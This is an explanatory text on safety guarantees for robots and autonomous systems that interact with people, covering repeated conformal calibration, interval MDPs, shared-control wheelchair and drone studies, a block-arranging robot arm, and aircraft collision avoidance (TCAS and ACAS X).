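| Vehicles | Method | Misses allowed | Misses | Collisions | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
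| 2 | Calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Calibrated repeatedly | 15% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Calibrated and retrained repeatedly | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated repeatedly | 10% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated and retrained repeatedly | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating only once was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so a designer cannot assume that ignoring reactions will err toward caution. Repeated calibration came much closer to the target, and retraining the predictor in each round as well gave the highest success rates.

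The early rounds would be unacceptable outside a simulator. The process starts with a radius of zero, and in the first round with two vehicles, 42.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision. A small change between rounds also does not prove that the behaviour has settled. With three vehicles and no retraining, the radius met the stopping rule after four rounds but began to change again in later rounds.

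When people react strongly enough to an agent, no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions about them from finite data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies environments whose data depend on the predictor in use, and measures this dependence by a sensitivity L. It proves that if L is at least 1, any method based on finitely many samples will, in at least one such environment, either miss its target coverage or return a region that includes every possible outcome. A robot that had to avoid such a region would have no safe place to move.

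### Putting reactions into the model set

The designer can avoid repeated calibration by including people's reactions in the model set from the start. A change of policy does not invalidate the set, because it already covers the response to every action. For example, an interval MDP can include a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 that a pedestrian steps out when the car brakes, and between 0 and 0.2 when it accelerates. Leader-follower models also describe how people respond to the robot's choice.

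The drawback is extra caution. In the invented example, the radius needed was 1 − 0.25r. Suppose the designer knows only that it is 1 − sr, where s is between 0 and 0.25. The worst case is s = 0, when giving people more room does not reduce their swerving, so the robot has to plan with a radius of 1 metre. Repeated calibration would reduce this to 0.8 metres, and in a narrow corridor the extra 20 centimetres could determine whether the robot can pass.

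The designer also needs evidence for the range of s, which data from one policy cannot provide. If the robot plans with a radius of 2 metres and the radius needed is 0.5 metres, people may be swerving less because the robot gives them extra room, or they may swerve that little however much room it gives them. Data from a second policy can distinguish these explanations, but the robot has to be safe while the engineers collect that data.

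For this reason, repeated calibration does not entirely replace worst-case planning. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a radius large enough for any policy the robot might follow, which is a worst-case assumption about how people react. A good model set can allow a smaller starting radius. If the engineers in the example began with the worst-case radius of 1 metre instead of 2, the first round of data would reduce it to 0.81 metres, and every run would still have the required margin.

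## What has been tested with people, and what does a guarantee cover?

Most of the policies described so far have been tested only on mathematical models of people. A computed example can show that an algorithm solves its model, but checking whether the model fits real behaviour requires recordings of people or live input from them. Only a physical trial also tests the sensors and people's reactions to a real machine.

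### People simulated by software

In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022) studied a drone that either a human operator or an automatic pilot can control. It has to take a good photo at each of four waypoints, using as little fuel as possible. A photo is good with probability 0.9 with an alert operator in control, 0.3 with a tired one and 0.6 with the automatic pilot. The software cannot observe whether the operator is tired, so it infers this from the photos.

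Suppose the software is 90 per cent sure that the operator is alert, and the next photo is bad. Bayes' rule lowers this belief to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.07) = 0.56. The operator's chance of a good photo is then 0.64, still slightly better than the automatic pilot's. After a second bad photo, the belief falls to 0.16 and the operator's chance to 0.39, so the automatic pilot should take over. (These figures ignore the chance that the operator becomes tired between photos.)

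The researchers also gave the software a wrong model, in which the operator had an even chance of being tired after seven tasks. When the simulated operator tired sooner, the software used much less fuel than an earlier method that assumed tiredness set in after a fixed number of tasks. In a second test, on the game Angry Birds, two programs of different skill stood in for the human. No people took part in either test, and the method maximises average reward instead of guaranteeing a threshold.

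In *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) computed policies for a robot arm that arranges blocks while a person may move them. They modelled the task as a turn-based stochastic game because the robot sometimes fails to grasp a block and the person chooses freely. If the person can make one move for each of the robot's moves, they can undo all its work, and no policy can guarantee that the robot finishes.

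Earlier methods avoided this problem by limiting the total number of human moves, for example to 30. Muvvala and colleagues object that, after the thirtieth move, such a robot would act as if there could be no more, although it has good reason to expect another. In one version of their model, the person instead has a 5 per cent chance at every state of stopping for good. This lets the robot win the game, but the guarantee doesn't cover someone who never stops.

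The computation grew quickly with the number of blocks and locations. With five blocks, nine locations and one human move per robot move, the game had 2.3 million states and took 11 minutes to solve. With ten locations, the program that builds the model ran out of memory.

### A simulated wheelchair with live drivers

In shared control, a person and a program both issue commands, and the robot follows a blend of the two. In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) asked five people to steer a simulated wheelchair across a room, represented as an 8 by 8 grid, while a robot vacuum cleaner moved at random. The specification had the same form as the car's, "(not crash) until target", with a required probability of 0.7.

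The method has three steps.

1. It infers what a person values from their commands, such as keeping away from the obstacle. This gives a human strategy, which assigns a probability to each command in each state.
2. The designer chooses a weight b(s) for the human strategy in each state s, with a low weight where that strategy is likely to cause a crash.
3. An algorithm finds a strategy for the program so that the blend meets the specification while changing the human strategy as little as possible.

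The probability of command a in state s is then

blend(s, a) = b(s) × human(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) × program(s, a).

For example, suppose that near the vacuum cleaner the person steers left with probability 0.8, the program does so with probability 0.1, and b(s) is 0.1. The wheelchair then goes left with probability 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17.

The published results are for one participant. His own strategy reached the target safely with probability 0.546, the program's with 0.906 and the blend with 0.747, so the blend met the required threshold of 0.7. He then drove again with assistance, and the researchers observed that the program mostly corrected his deliberately bad decisions. They also simulated the blended strategy, which avoided a crash in roughly 70 per cent of runs. That simulation used the strategy fitted to his commands, so it checks the calculation but not whether the fitted strategy describes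 him well. A threshold of 0.7 allows three failures in ten runs, which is far too many for a real wheelchair.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) improved the third step. Its algorithm picks a limit on how much any command's probability may change and checks whether a strategy within that limit meets the specification. It then raises or lowers the limit, halving the remaining range each time. For the same human strategy, a change of at most 0.03 was enough to meet the specification, compared with 0.15 for the earlier algorithm.

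A small change leaves the driver more control but also makes the result sensitive to errors in the estimate of the driver's strategy. The unassisted strategy, which succeeds with probability only 0.546, differs from the corrected one by at most 0.03 for any command. If the driver and the program have equal weight, errors of up to 0.06 in the estimate could therefore cancel the whole improvement.

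The researchers calculated that 1,060 demonstrations would be enough to estimate the probability of success to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence. But they treat each command as a separate observation, and successive commands in one run are not independent.

In a second experiment, three people steered a simulated drone that had to keep visiting three regions in turn while avoiding enemy drones and restricted zones. The human strategy again missed the 0.7 requirement. The table shows how much the method had to change that strategy when it also had to limit the average time to reach the next region.

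| Required probability | Limit on average time | Largest change to a command's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.60 |

Under the strictest requirements, the drone's behaviour in some states had little to do with what the person wanted.

The guarantee depends on a single strategy fitted to each person, so it is not a worst-case value over a set of models. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people do not adapt to the assistance. A driver who feels the wheelchair correcting their mistakes may start to steer more boldly, which would make the fitted strategy out of date. Costen and colleagues also criticise the assumption that a person's performance never changes through learning or tiredness.

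### Physical trials

Muvvala and colleagues also had a real robot arm play tic-tac-toe against a person. In their model, either player's marker could land some distance from the intended cell, with a typical error of about one cell's width. The robot moved first and took the centre. When maximising its own chance of winning, it later preferred cells with few empty neighbours, which left less room for a misplaced marker. When minimising the person's chance of winning, it tried to leave many empty cells around the person's best move, so that the person was more likely to miss. The paper doesn't report the number of players or the win rate, so the trial shows only that a robot can carry out such a policy.

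Schaefer and colleagues tested their drone with a person in eight flights of about a minute each. The drone must always have a position available that a nearby person cannot reach. In the tests, it also had to stay three metres in front of the person, who walked and turned freely. It kept an average distance of 3.2 metres, and nobody had to intervene. The camera system often lost track of parts of the person's body, and the software then enlarged the region those parts might have reached.

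Eight flights without a failure are weak statistical evidence. Even if the flights were independent, the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of failure would run from 0 to 0.37. Bringing the upper end below 0.05 would take 72 flights without a failure. The case for the drone's safety therefore depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

The researchers also tested a simulated drone on 50 recorded human movements and made the drone's predictions inaccurate. The drone always stayed at least half a metre from the person, while every competing method came too close in some runs. In a corridor two metres wide, with a ceiling too low for the drone to fly over the person, it again avoided the person every time but reached its goal in only 82 per cent of runs.

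The simulated drone's predictions used a maximum speed of one metre per second for every part of the body, which is slower than ordinary walking. With margins for the size of the body and the drone, the predicted regions still contained every recorded position. But the recorded people could not react to the drone, and the researchers leave reactive and hostile crowds to future work. Lu and colleagues ran trials in which people could react, and some near-misses occurred.

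### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Aviation has taken computed policies closer to everyday use. When two aircraft may be about to collide, a collision avoidance system advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The current system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a policy computed from an MDP. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe it as an accepted international standard in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), but regulations still require large aircraft to carry TCAS.

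According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the policy's designers approximate the possible situations by a grid and use the MDP to compute a table of scores for the possible advisories. In flight, the computer estimates the scores for the current situation from nearby grid points and chooses an advisory. There are 16 advisories, plus a message that no action is necessary.

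An aircraft collision-avoidance system has to allow for both the other aircraft and its own pilot, who may respond late or not at all. TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds after exactly five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a constant rate. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which only 13 per cent of responses were as prompt and as strong as the design assumed. The other 87 per cent could include slow or gentle responses as well as ignored advisories. The paper attributes the problem to frequent false alarms and pilots' reluctance to make drastic manoeuvres, so the system's own alarms may have changed how pilots respond to it.

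ACAS X replaces the fixed delay with a probabilistic model of the pilot's response, and its policy balances safety against unnecessary alerts. The calculation averages over this one model instead of optimising for the worst pilot in a set, so the policy is not max-min. *Adaptive Stress Testing* lists pilot delay as one reason some risk of a near-collision remains.

Katz and colleagues report that passenger and cargo jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, with about one mid-air collision every 650 million hours, or roughly one every nine years. Simulation studies estimate that the collision-avoidance system TCAS reduces the risk about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it. But flight planning and air traffic control prevent most conflicts before TCAS has to act, so the low collision rate is not evidence that a collision-avoidance policy would be safe without other layers of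 protection, which a robot in a hospital corridor may not have.

### What two 95 per cent figures guarantee

Suppose a designer uses data to build a model set that contains the true model with probability 0.95, then finds a policy with a worst-case value of 0.95 over that set. The guaranteed probability of success is

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

The other 0.0975 has two parts. With probability 0.05, the set misses the true model and nothing is guaranteed. With probability at most 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, the set contains the true model but the run still fails. The real probability of success may be higher than 0.9025, because the policy may do better than its worst case and may also work under models outside the set.

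This figure applies to the whole process, from collecting the data to a single run. Once the designer has collected the data, the set either contains the true model for every later run or for none of them. If 1,000 robots use the same set, there is a 5 per cent chance that none of them has any guarantee. If the set instead covered 95 per cent of people and each robot met a new person on every run, a person outside the set would affect only one run.

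The designer can reach a combined guarantee of 0.95 with a confidence of 0.99 and a worst-case value of 0.96, because 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.9504. With Hoeffding's inequality, raising the confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 makes each interval about 20 per cent wider, or requires 44 per cent more observations to keep the same width. Raising the worst-case value may be harder, because a policy that achieves the higher value may not exist.

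### What the guarantee leaves out

The calculation assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. At the crossing, the state includes the pedestrian's position but not whether they have noticed the car. If pedestrians who have noticed the car behave differently for the rest of the encounter, transition probabilities based on position alone cannot describe their behaviour correctly.

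The policy also needs the current state as an input. If the probability of a serious sensing error during a run is at most 0.02, the designer can subtract 0.02 from the guarantee, which leaves 0.8825. The subtraction is valid even if sensing errors are more likely in difficult runs, but the designer needs evidence for the 0.02 bound.

Another option is to include sensing in the plan. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that can locate itself accurately in some areas but not in others. Its specification limits the risk of entering forbidden regions, given how uncertain the robot is about its position. The best route therefore passes through areas where the robot's sensors work well. Planning this way requires an accurate model of the sensors.

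An error in the specification cannot be subtracted in this way, because a run that causes an unlisted harm still counts as a success. In the nine-cell crossing, a near miss counts as safe, and a drone that never touches anyone may still frighten a person into falling. The designer can add such harms once someone has thought of them, but cannot use the calculation to find the ones that are missing.

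People may behave in ways that the set does not include, such as running when the model allows only walking. A policy with generous margins may still succeed, but the worst-case value no longer guarantees that it will.

### Is modelling people the main obstacle?

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists five challenges in proving that AI-based systems are correct. The first is modelling the environment, including people. The others are writing specifications, modelling systems that learn, building fast enough tools for training and verification, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

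Their argument begins with the successes of formal verification, such as checking device drivers. The interface between a driver and its environment is well defined, so engineers can let the environment do anything within known limits. This usually includes some behaviour that can't occur, but that does little harm. But for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables, and allowing every conceivable behaviour would produce so many false warnings that the check would be useless. In synthesis, allowing too many behaviours can mean that no policy meets the threshold.

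Learning from data makes the set smaller, but the result depends on the data's quality and on which features of behaviour the designer chose to measure. Seshia and colleagues therefore want learned models to represent their own uncertainty, as the convex sets for human drivers do.

They also propose identifying assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the system to meet its specification, then having the system monitor those assumptions as it runs. Ideally, the system would assume as little as possible, but it may have to assume more so that it can check its assumptions quickly and explain them to a human operator. They had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

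A monitor can detect a broken assumption only after someone has broken it. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s assumes that people walk, and someone two metres away starts running towards it at 4 m/s. They will meet in 0.4 seconds, which may be too soon for the robot to notice and stop. The policy therefore needs enough margin to stay safe while the robot responds.

Tumova and colleagues describe a related approach for an underwater vehicle. Their algorithm finds the largest disturbances under which a controller can still meet the specification, instead of fixing the strength of the currents in advance. The operators can then decide whether conditions are calm enough to launch.

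The same idea could apply to a pedestrian. In the earlier example, where a car passes someone who might cross at either of two steps, the car meets a threshold of 0.9 if the crossing probability at each step is at most 0.051. The designer then only needs evidence that the probability is within this limit, not a precise estimate.

Muvvala and colleagues respond to the difficulty by assuming less about people. They argue that a stochastic game is more robust than a model in which people act at random, because it also covers people who pursue their own aims. But allowing for more behaviour can lower the guaranteed value, as it did when the person could undo every move.

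TCAS is evidence that a system can be useful even with a poor model of people. It reduces risk by an estimated factor of eight, despite the mismatch found around Boston. However, that estimate comes from simulations, which also have to model pilots.

The computing power required is also a serious obstacle, as the robot arm's game with five blocks showed. In 2026, Tumova and colleagues still listed uncertainty, inaccurate models and heavy computation as limits on practical use. They also mention work that adds temporal logic to robots driven by large language models. Checking such a robot's plan does not remove the need to model the people around it.

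Mistakes in modelling a person are harder to notice than limits on computation, because a program with a wrong model still returns a policy and a probability, whereas a program given too large a problem runs out of time or memory. The evidence does not establish that modelling people is the greater obstacle.
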